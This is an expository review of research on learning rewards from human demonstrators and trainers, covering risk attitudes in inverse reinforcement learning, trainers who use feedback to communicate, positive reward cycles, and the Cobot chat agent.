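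Gagne and Dayan fitted two models to each person, one in which people judged options by their estimated average and one in which they judged them by CVaR, with an α fitted to each person. After a penalty for its two extra parameters, the CVaR model fitted slightly better on average, but it was the better model for only 40% of participants. For many of those, the improvement was large, and many had an α below 0.2, so they judged options by less than the worst fifth of the possibilities.

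Compared with the CVaR model, the risk-neutral model underestimated how quickly these people learned from results and overestimated their tendency to repeat their last choice. Gagne and Dayan showed why with a simulation in which a player had to choose option A for six trials and could then switch to B. Option A stopped giving rewards after the seventh trial. A risk-neutral player switched on trial 10, while players with an α of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. The cautious players had noticed that A was getting worse, but they avoided B for longer because they knew less about it.

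This is the reverse of the exploring driver who adds a bonus to routes she has rarely tried. A learner that watches a cautious person and doesn't account for her caution could take her extra trials of A as evidence that A gives more reward. Gagne and Dayan did not test this, since they were modelling choices and not learning a reward for a machine. Some habit remained in the CVaR model, so risk aversion doesn't explain all of the repetition. When they generated choices from the model and estimated α again, the new values had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the originals, which is high enough to detect a general tendency but too low to give a reliable estimate for any one person. The participants were choosing for themselves, and nobody knows whether someone who avoids uncertain options would also rate a robot lower for choosing them.

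### Inferring a risk attitude together with a cost

Researchers have modeled demonstrators' attitudes to risk in inverse reinforcement learning since at least 2017. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, assumed that a demonstrator evaluates costs with a coherent risk measure, such as CVaR. Coherent risk measures satisfy four axioms, one of which is that spreading a risk never makes it worse. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended the approach to people who plan several steps ahead.

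Singh and colleagues' method relies on a theorem about coherent risk measures. According to the theorem, anyone who uses such a measure behaves as if she had a set of probability distributions in mind and judged each action by the one that makes it look worst. They call this set the risk envelope. It contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral person and every possible distribution for the most cautious person.

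If the learner knows the costs or rewards, each choice narrows the envelope. Suppose a driver picks B over C. The highest chance she allows for C yielding nothing must be at least 2/3, because at 2/3, C is worth 18 × 1/3 = 6, the same as B. If she also picks C over a certain 4, that chance can be at most 7/9. The algorithm starts with every distribution and, after each demonstration, removes those that do not fit it.

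If the learner doesn't know the costs either, it assumes that they are a weighted sum of known features, such as the gap to the car in front. Everything in the demonstrator's calculation is then a probability multiplied by a weight, and the algorithm treats each product as one unknown. Suppose it finds these products for a driver following another car:

| | Being too close | Falling behind | Total |
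|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Leader does something else | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The probabilities add up to 1, and the weights can be scaled to do the same, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no choices. The row totals are therefore the probabilities she acts on, and the column totals are her weights. In practice the products are only approximate, and the algorithm does not require them to come from a single set of probabilities and weights, so they can imply different estimates of the weights. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether these estimates are close together. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimates were close to each other and to the true weights.

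This approach becomes intractable for longer tasks, so Singh and colleagues instead looked for the envelope and weights that made the observed actions most probable under an exponential formula. They tested this on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing (30% chance), accelerated (30%), braked (30%) or changed lanes (10%). Participants knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The model learned from one minute of driving and predicted another.

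Predictions of the distance between the cars improved for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22%, compared with a risk-neutral model. The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. According to her inferred envelope, she acted as if the leader would brake 50% to 85% of the time. The two models did equally well for a driver who stayed about three lengths behind.

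The inferred weights for a third driver resemble the collision example. The risk-sensitive model gave a weight of 0.07 to being too close and 0.64 to falling behind, while the risk-neutral model gave 0.19 and 0.23. The risk-neutral model therefore explained part of the driver's caution as a stronger dislike of being close and much less interest in keeping up. But for the driver who stayed six lengths back, the two models gave similar weights and only their predictions differed. Singh and colleagues conclude that changing the cost function alone cannot reproduce every kind of caution.

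Nobody knew these drivers' true weights, so the experiment shows better prediction but can't show that the learned reward is more accurate. The envelope also doesn't separate a driver's attitude to risk from her beliefs about the odds. Someone who has watched the leader for a minute or two may believe that it brakes more often than it does, and telling her the odds might correct that mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later made this kind of learning more efficient by choosing situations likely to reveal parts of the envelope that earlier demonstrations had not.

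Ratliff and Mazumdar assumed that the learner already knows the reward. They estimated only the demonstrator's loss aversion and the curvature of her value function, adjusting both step by step until the model's choices matched hers. They tested the method on simulated people in a grid and in a model of ride-sharing in Washington, D.C., where a passenger decides whether to take a car now or wait for the price to fall. The ride-sharing model used real prices and journey times. When the fitted value function had the wrong shape, the method still found the demonstrator's most likely path, but its action probabilities were off by 5.4% on average, compared with 1.5% when the shape was right.

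Even when the reward is known, a teacher's behaviour may reveal little about her attitude to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) shows that many utility functions can explain the same demonstrations. If a driver picks A over C, we learn only that 10 is worth at least half as much to her as 18. If her utility is a power of pay, the exponent could be anything up to 1.18, so she could be risk-averse, risk-neutral or mildly risk-seeking. If she also picks B over C, the exponent must be below 0.63, so she is clearly risk-averse. Demonstrations from several environments therefore help, but demonstrations that involve no chance give no information about attitudes to risk. Lazzati and Metelli call learning the reward and the utility together the most interesting version of the problem, and leave it open.

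If a teacher maximizes expected utility in a single choice between known gambles, her utility u(x) can serve as the reward, and a robot that maximizes it will be as cautious as she is. Over several steps, an ordinary reward usually can't capture her attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person who can take a certain €50 or gamble on €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble after earning €1,000 but to take the €50 after earning nothing. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot make the choice depend on past earnings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that such rewards cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks. Adding past earnings to the state would solve the problem, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

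### Bias or preference

A collision penalty of 890 is "too high" only if the teacher's extra caution is a mistake. If she means it, the designers' figure of 100 leaves out something she cares about. People who disagree about whether her caution is a mistake would build different robots from the same data.

Those who see a risk attitude as a preference can point out that expected utility theory, the classic account of rational choice, allows any amount of risk aversion. A driver who needs 6 to pay her rent has a good reason to prefer a certain 6 to an even chance of 18. A robot that treated her preference as a mistake would risk her rent by choosing the gamble for its higher average. Coherent risk measures can be defended in a similar way, because their axioms were meant to make judgements of risk rational, and someone who judges by the worst outcomes can satisfy all of them.

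The case for treating a teacher's attitude to risk as a bias is that some such attitudes are inconsistent. The driver with standard prospect-theory values prefers A when she compares her pay with 0 and C when she compares it with 18, although the routes and the pay are the same. Singh and colleagues describe a famous example by Daniel Ellsberg, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, which suggests they think the second has fewer red balls. They still prefer the first when black wins, which suggests they think the second has fewer black balls. No utility function for winning and losing can explain both choices.

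Plans can contradict later choices too. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, a person judges each option by the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. Her first move has a 90% chance of winning 2. Otherwise she reaches a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and loses 2 the rest of the time. At the start, she plans to gamble, because the worst 10% of outcomes average 0.7 under that plan and 0 if she plans to take the certain option. But if she reaches the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes average −2, so she refuses it. A learner would therefore get different answers from asking her to compare plans and from watching her act.

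Consistent versions of CVaR also have odd consequences. One version, which Singh and colleagues use in their driving model, applies the same caution again at each step. In a longer version of Gagne and Dayan's example, it leads a person to accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 5, even though the larger loss would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance even if she reached the second choice.

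A teacher's attitude to risk may be part error and part preference. If she knows that the chance of a collision is 1% but acts as if it were 4%, her behavior is easier to call an error than it would be if she wanted to be sure of making the rent. Loss aversion is harder to classify as either.

Who bears the risk, and how often, also matters. Over 10,000 trips, route C yields about 90,000, give or take 900, while B yields 60,000. A teacher who prefers B for a single trip might well choose C for a company running a fleet, and if she doesn't, the company has good reason to overrule her. This argument is much weaker for collisions, because a low accident rate across the fleet doesn't help a pedestrian who is hit.

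Ratliff and Mazumdar distinguish models of how people choose from models of how they ought to choose. Prospect theory is the first kind, so even if it fits a teacher's choices better, designers still have to decide whether the robot should copy her attitude to risk. If they used a learner like Tung and colleagues', which estimates the reward weights and the risk parameters separately, they could have the robot either maximise the average of the learned reward or weigh risks as the teacher does. Tung and colleagues measured regret against the action the simulated teacher would choose, which in effect treats her attitude to risk as something the robot should respect.

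## Trainers who use feedback to instruct rather than to score

A trainer can want exactly what the designers want and still mislead a robot, because she is using the "good" button to teach. She may press it when the robot does badly but better than yesterday, or just before a turn to hint at which way to go. These presses are useful if the robot's learning algorithm accounts for why she made them, but if it simply adds them up as rewards, the robot may learn behavior she didn't intend.

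### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people give rewards in the form that reinforcement learning assumes. In a video game built for the study, the player watches a simulated robot, Sophie, learn to bake a cake by picking up ingredients and tools and using them on one another. The player can drag the mouse at any time to send a reward between −1 and 1. The instructions said that clicking on an object first would tell Sophie that the reward was about that object, but the program treated all rewards alike.

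Eighteen people played and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could finish alone. All but one succeeded in teaching Sophie the task. The instructions described the messages as feedback, yet 15 players sent rewards about an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Sophie had done nothing with these objects yet, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret the rewards as hints to pick them up. For eight players, fewer than half of the rewards about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used.

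Sophie's learning algorithm could not represent a hint. It used Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts an estimate of Q(s,a) after each action, using the latest reward and the estimated value of the next state. For example, if Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, the player might reward the empty bowl with +1 to hint that she should pick it up. If all the estimates start at 0, the game's learning rate of 0.3 raises the value of putting the eggs back to 0.3. This makes Sophie more likely to put the eggs back next time, which is not what the player wanted.

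The game's design may have encouraged hinting, because players had no other way to tell Sophie what to do and clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it. Many tried hinting early and stopped when it seemed to have no effect.

Players also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of rewards positive. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, players may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. The researchers planned to let Sophie undo an action after a negative reward, which would help if the lack of reaction was the cause, but not if players were trying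 to be encouraging.

Knox and Stone found the same surplus of praise in their own data. Of 46 people who trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave mostly praise.

### Positive reward cycles

Too much praise can ruin a learner that adds up its rewards. Suppose a delivery robot is five steps from a customer's door, and the run ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away, so she has labelled every step correctly. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the door earns

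1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

Stepping forwards and backwards for ever earns

(1 − 0.5 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

The robot can earn slightly more, 27.6, by walking four steps and then pacing up and down just outside the door. Either way, it never delivers the parcel. Researchers call a loop like this a positive reward cycle because it returns the agent to where it started with a net gain.

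The trainer could break the cycle by giving a reward of about 25 for the last step instead of 1. She could also raise the penalty for a backward step to 1, so that pacing gains nothing. This is close to the potential-based shaping described earlier, in which an agent loses the credit for progress when it goes back. The designers could also make the robot give less weight to future rewards. If the discount factor is below about 0.82, the robot does best by going to the door.

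### Training a virtual dog

People who expect a learner to maximise its rewards should avoid creating such cycles. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people do avoid them. The researchers asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of a garden. Each dog took one step, and together the trials covered every possible step. After each step, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

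The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that led up the path and back to the start through the garden. The totals averaged +1.20 and were positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that maximised its rewards would have kept repeating the loop.

Ho and colleagues found some evidence that participants believed dogs think ahead. When asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 92% said yes. If a scolding is as bad as praise is good, that answer implies a discount factor of at least 0.79 per step. The evidence is not conclusive, since a dog might like the whole sequence without being able to work out how to get it.

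Participants trained the dog in two main ways, each used by 17 people. One group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues call this state training. Twelve of the 17 people who used it had mentioned going to the house when they described the task beforehand, so most had probably understood the task. State training creates an even worse cycle, because a dog can collect treats by walking back and forth along the path. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising dog.

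In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to move at random at first, follow the path perfectly on days six and seven, and walk the loop on day eight. This time 24 of the 37 people gave the loop a positive total, and the average was +0.67. The trainers' rewards for correct steps shrank over the eight days but stayed positive, even after the dog had mastered the route.

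Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to comment on what the learner has just done. Their 2019 paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describes a learner that interprets feedback this way. It starts with a prior over the policies the teacher might have in mind and updates it by Bayes' rule after each response. If it expects praise after 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, a single "good" multiplies by nine the odds that the step was correct. Because the learner is not designed to maximize praise, it gains nothing by repeating praised steps instead of finishing the task.

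The 2019 paper also reports experiments in which people trained real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward while others treated feedback as a signal. These experiments were important because a trainer who sees a dog exploiting her praise could give less of it for intermediate steps. Across all the experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people had a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate.

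These participants were scoring an agent, so this is more direct evidence about trainers than most of the research on curiosity and risk. However, the agents were cartoon dogs, which Ho and colleagues chose partly because people know dogs better than robots. Someone training a delivery robot might have different expectations.

### Short-sighted robots and endless tasks

Knox and Stone looked for positive cycles in the feedback people gave to software agents that were learning from them. They first took reward models fitted to the feedback of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on the hill-climbing car, and had a reinforcement learning algorithm maximise each one. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. The failing agents collected more predicted praise than those that reached the top. But TAMER uses only immediate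 reward, and these people might have trained a far-sighted agent differently.

Knox and Stone ran an experiment in which 42 people trained agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 squares to a goal 19 steps away, and each run ended at the goal. Fewer agents succeeded at higher discount factors. Trainers seemed to adapt, since all of those whose agent had a discount factor of 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those with 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive cycle, including half of those from trainers who mostly punished.

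A discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, avoids the problem, but the trainer then has to teach every step. Knox and Stone also tried making the task continuous, so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start, where it could earn more rewards. In the delivery example, a robot that keeps walking to the door and starting again gets +1 on every step, which is worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, while pacing outside the door is still worth less than 28.

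When 107 new trainers taught the continuous version, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, but those with high discount factors also learned more about where the goal was. Of the 19 agents trained successfully at 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten squares that Knox and Stone tested away from the usual route. When they blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at a discount factor of 0.9 and none at lower ones.

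The grid was small enough for these agents to update the value of every square about 40 times per step. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate its updates on nearby states. When Knox and Stone imposed this limit, success fell sharply, apparently because nearby squares had accumulated praise while distant ones still had a value of zero. They recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and more research on far-sighted learning in continuous tasks.

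Neither approach solves the problem of state training. If the trainer gives +1 for every step on the path in either direction, a short-sighted robot gets no more reward for going forwards than for going backwards. In the continuous task, pacing is worth 100, the same as making deliveries.

### Praise that depends on the learner

Both approaches still assume that the same step deserves the same feedback whenever the robot takes it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed that people don't give feedback this way. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. In the first two rounds, each participant saw one of three dogs: a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, or a "good" dog that took the shortest safe route. In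 the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback that the three groups gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been doing worse and to punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

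A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the delivery robot picks each of its three routes a third of the time, and their Q values are 10 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. Then V is 8.3, and the advantages are 1.7 for A, −2.3 for B and 0.7 for C. A trainer who gives the advantage as feedback will praise C at first. Once the robot takes A on 90% of trips and C on the rest, V is 9.9, so she will give C −0.9 and A only 0.1.

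The dog experiment fits this account only partly. An "alright" dog that repeats its detour does no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is 0, but people gave it feedback of −18.3. They also punished it slightly more than the "good" dog, which had got worse, although the difference was not statistically significant. Participants may have been judging both whether the dog had improved and whether the step was right.

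TAMER can go wrong when a trainer's feedback reflects the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the robot's current behavior. It learns a score of 1.7 for A and 0.7 for C. The trainer then praises A less, only because the robot has learned it, and A's score drifts down towards 0.1. Once that score falls below 0.7, the robot switches to C. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a physical robot unlearning a behavior in this way.

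Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s,a) keeps the robot from favouring an action simply because it takes it often. As praise for A fades to zero, the changes stop and the robot keeps taking A.

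MacGlashan and colleagues show that the robot's policy converges to a local optimum if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. Their proof also allows the trainer to add any amount that does not depend on the action. If she adds 2 to every score to be encouraging, the effects of the added points cancel out on average and the robot still learns to take the same action. This is useful because people praise so much, but the proof does not cover a trainer who gives extra encouragement only for certain actions.

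A trainer would need to know the robot's policy to give the advantage exactly, but in practice she has to estimate it by watching. People may be good at this. In the eight-day experiment with the virtual dog, participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated on average at 0.93 with how well the script made it behave.

MacGlashan and colleagues used a real-time version of COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The algorithm matches each signal to slightly earlier actions, because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond. COACH, like Q-learning, would therefore credit a hint about the next action to a previous one.

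### What silence means

If the trainer does not respond, COACH leaves its policy unchanged. The early version of TAMER also ignored silence, but the version in Knox and Stone's grid experiments updated its model at every step, so it treated silence as a score of 0. Robert Loftin and colleagues found that some trainers mostly praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly punish mistakes and say nothing about correct actions. They also found that silence can carry information once the learner knows which strategy a trainer is using.

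Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions, punishes 10% of wrong ones and otherwise stays silent. Silence then follows 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, so it makes the odds that the action was wrong 4.5 times higher. If a trainer instead punishes 80% of wrong actions and praises 10% of correct ones, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right, so a learner that mistakes one trainer for the other will update in the wrong direction whenever the trainer is silent.

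Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL, includes the trainer's habits in its teacher model and can learn them during training. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, it still assumes that feedback does not depend on the agent's current policy. A trainer who gradually stops praising a mastered action would break this assumption, because her silence would mean something different at the end of training than at the beginning.

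### Literal and pedagogic demonstrations

Demonstrators can also teach deliberately, by choosing actions that reveal the task instead of just doing it well. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot should assume that people teach this way. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. A "literal" person who may use both chooses each half the time. A "pedagogic" person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

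Two robots start with even odds that the grass is forbidden, and both see someone stay on the pavement. The literal robot, which assumes the person is not trying to teach, concludes that there is a two-thirds chance the grass is forbidden. The pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, is certain of it, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just going for a walk.

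Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and the robot share the same payoff, the four possible pairs always rank as follows, with ties allowed:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof takes three steps. The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person, so no other robot can do better with her. Teaching is meant to help the literal robot, which therefore does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one. The literal robot also responds as well as possible to a literal person. So mistaking a teacher for someone who is just doing the task is never worse than the opposite mistake.

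The theorem requires that the person's teaching helps a literal robot, or at least does no harm. Praise that creates a positive cycle can fail this condition. If a robot treats feedback as reward to maximise, a trainer who praises every correct step may do worse than one who gives a single reward at the door. So the theorem does not justify treating praise as reward, even though that might sound like the literal interpretation.

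To test the result on people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an experiment in *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Half of the conditions asked for literal behaviour, and participants earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they were also paid for the points that another person would earn after seeing the demonstration. These participants more often visited several safe colours, or repeatedly looped over safe tiles, to show that the tiles were safe.

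The model of a pedagogic demonstrator has the same form as r + λw, where w is the increase in the learner's belief in the true reward. The demonstrator therefore gives up some points on the grid to be informative. Both robots knew the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours, and each had to guess the right one.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant.

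One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people in the pedagogic condition better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have been higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

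A model that predicted people's actions better did not help the robot. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen using an example with two possible rewards, X and Y, and three possible demonstrations. Only the middle demonstration is ambiguous, because each of the others occurs under just one reward. In the data, the middle demonstration appears once under X and twice under Y.

Both models predict that a person with reward X gives the middle demonstration a third of the time. For Y, the first model predicts a third and the second predicts two-thirds. The figure in the data is a third, so the first model makes the observed demonstrations four times as probable. But under the first model, the middle demonstration is equally likely to come from a person with X or Y, whereas the second correctly favours Y. The probability of identifying all the rewards correctly is 0.125 under the first model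 and 0.148 under the second. Designers who choose a teacher model by how well it predicts behaviour may therefore end up with worse estimates of the reward.

This evidence comes from people demonstrating a task to another person, not from trainers scoring a robot. A trainer may vary just as much in how deliberately she teaches, but we can't use these demonstrations to estimate how much this affects scores.

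### What people say they would teach

In the experiments above, the researchers decided what kind of signal people could give. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) instead showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning and asked how they would help. One robot was learning to clean a room without hitting the furniture, and the other, an arm, was learning to push a box of medication across a table. Participants watched each robot early, midway and late in training, which produced 204 written answers. They could not intervene, so they could not adapt to how a robot responded.

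Hilpert and colleagues sorted people's objectives into three kinds. Behavioural objectives concern how the robot does the task, such as slowing down or not going back over the same ground. Goal objectives concern results, such as getting the medication or not breaking a vase. Knowledge objectives concern what the robot understands, such as where the dirt is or what the target is for.

A trainer could press "good" for several reasons when a cleaning robot turns towards a patch of dirt. She might be praising a smooth turn, encouraging the robot to clean that patch next, or trying to tell it that the patch is dirt. A reward model that records only the turn and the score cannot distinguish between these reasons, although each would call for different behaviour in a room with a different layout.

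Some participants judged a robot by how much it had improved, and others by what the task required. This fits the mixed feedback in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. Some also said they would deliberately withhold feedback, for example once the robot had begun to learn the best path. Others wanted to add a sensor or remove some of the vases, which a feedback button does not allow.

Participants described what they would do, and they may act differently with a robot in front of them. The researchers also asked how they would help the robot learn, which encourages people to think like teachers. One researcher did most of the coding, and colleagues reviewed the categories. Hilpert and colleagues call the study exploratory and recommend larger studies with robots that respond to the teacher.

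## Trainers who get bored, want amusement or stop responding

When a trainer withholds feedback on purpose, the robot could in principle learn the reason. But many trainers simply stop responding. They may be satisfied, bored or in another room, and in each case the robot can record only that nobody pressed a button.

### Cobot

The designers of a chat program called Cobot encountered all three kinds of trainer in 2000. Cobot ran in LambdaMOO, an online community founded in 1990 where people met as characters in the rooms of a text-based mansion. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) explains that Cobot was already popular there for answering questions about who talked to whom. In May 2000 the designers also let it act on its own initiative and learn from users which actions they liked.

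Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, or comment on the mood of the room. Four actions raised sports or politics, either by proposing the topic or by quoting a sentence from that section of the *Boston Globe*. The other two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces an opinion and everyone who shares it joins in.

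Users could reward or punish Cobot at any time, and the program credited the signal to its latest action. Hugs and spanks, which users already exchanged in play, counted as weaker signals. Some people probably also rewarded Cobot for answering their questions, which was not one of the nine actions, so the program credited those rewards to the wrong action.

Cobot kept a separate value function for each user, which estimated how good each action was, and combined the functions of the users in the room. Isbell and colleagues did this partly because users have different tastes. They also expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and didn't want them to decide how Cobot treated everyone else. Cobot had to learn quickly, because users who saw no effect would lose interest in giving feedback.

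In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Of those users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. User M alone gave 594, almost a fifth of the total. For most users Cobot learned to choose nearly at random, because they had given too little feedback or had no consistent preference. But for User M it learned to start a roll call 99% of the time, and for User S, who gave 69 events, it learned to comment on the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Its behaviour shifted towards these preferences whenever M or S was present.

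Cobot's average reward went down, which would usually mean the experiment had failed, but Isbell and colleagues concluded that average reward was the wrong measure. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, and a feature they loved at first could later irritate them, so the preferences Cobot was learning kept changing. Satisfied users also stopped giving feedback, whether positive or negative. Users M and S both responded less as the months passed, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

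M and S show that trainers can stop giving feedback while an agent does exactly what they rewarded. I would be more careful about calling M and S satisfied, since people tired of training Cobot would also have stopped.

 

Isbell and colleagues judged Cobot by whether its choices matched the rewards each user had given, and found near-perfect agreement for M. This tests the algorithm well, but it can't show whether M still enjoyed roll calls in the fifth month.

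*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how some users began competing for places on Cobot's list of "playmates", the users who interacted with it most. A hug counted as both an interaction and a reward, so anyone who hugged Cobot to overtake a rival also rewarded whatever it had just done.

### Bored with the behaviour, or with the job

A trainer who gets bored with an agent's behavior may start giving it negative feedback. That feedback was useful for Cobot, which was meant to amuse people. But a trainer who is tired of watching a delivery robot take route A may press "bad" even though route A still earns the most reward.

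A learner that averages all its feedback is slow to react to boredom. Suppose a user values the first roll call at 1 and each later one at 0.1 less, and scores them all honestly. She is indifferent to the eleventh and dislikes the twelfth, but her average score stays above zero until the 21st. If the learner's only alternative is silence, worth 0, it will make ten roll calls that she dislikes before it stops for good. Her interest might return after a month's break, but the learner won't detect this because it no longer makes roll calls.

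Giving recent scores more weight shortens the delay but makes the estimate noisier. Designers can also record repetition as part of the state, as Isbell and colleagues did. Their agent, Cobot, tracked whether it had already used its current roll call and whether other people had just made one. It learned that one user, O, particularly disliked repetitive roll calls.

A trainer who is bored with training responds less often or less carefully. If she is the only trainer, fewer responses mostly mean slower learning. With many trainers, they also give more weight to the preferences of those who keep responding. If Cobot had pooled everyone's feedback, M alone would have supplied nearly a fifth of it.

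### What silence can mean

A silent trainer may approve, may not care, or may have left. She may also be annoyed, but not enough to do anything about it. Say these four are equally likely at first, and that an approving trainer stays silent after 90% of actions, an indifferent one after 95%, an annoyed one after 60% and an absent one always. If each response is independent of the last, the probabilities change like this:

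| Trainer | At first | After 1 silence | After 10 silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 25% | 26% | 18% |
| Doesn't care | 25% | 28% | 31% |
| Has left | 25% | 29% | 51% |
| Is annoyed | 25% | 17% | 0.3% |

A learner can infer very little from a trainer's silence after a single action. Silence after ten actions in a row makes annoyance very unlikely, but it is stronger evidence that the trainer is absent than that the trainer approves. It therefore helps to know whether the trainer is there. Cobot could detect who was in the room but not who was paying attention, and Isbell and colleagues suspected that one user ignored it when he was with many friends.

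Counting silence as a score of 0 penalises an agent when its trainer is satisfied and stops responding. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each of a robot's first ten trips by route A and then stops. After 100 trips, A's average is 0.1, so route B looks better if the robot tried it once, early on, and received +0.5. Ignoring silence avoids this problem, but the feedback then comes only from people who respond. If five users in 100 love a joke and reward it, while the other 95 find it slightly annoying and do nothing, all the recorded feedback on the joke is positive.

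The same problem affects comparisons between agents, because an agent that never quite satisfies its trainers can collect more reward over a year than one that satisfies them in the first week.

### Teaching, critiquing and deliberate bad moves

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested whether trainers' attentiveness changes when they think of themselves as teachers. Students watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. One hypothesis was that teachers would stop responding once the agent played reasonably well, and another was that they would be more engaged.

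The researchers froze a copy of each agent after every 80 moves and had it play 20 games. Neither the copies' performance nor the frequency of feedback differed significantly between the groups. The Bayes factors in favour of no effect were 4.28 for performance and 4.67 for feedback, so the results were more than four times as probable if the role made no difference as under a standard range of possible effects. This is fairly good evidence that the role makes no difference in sessions of 720 moves, but it is little evidence about trainers who have months to get bored, like Cobot's.

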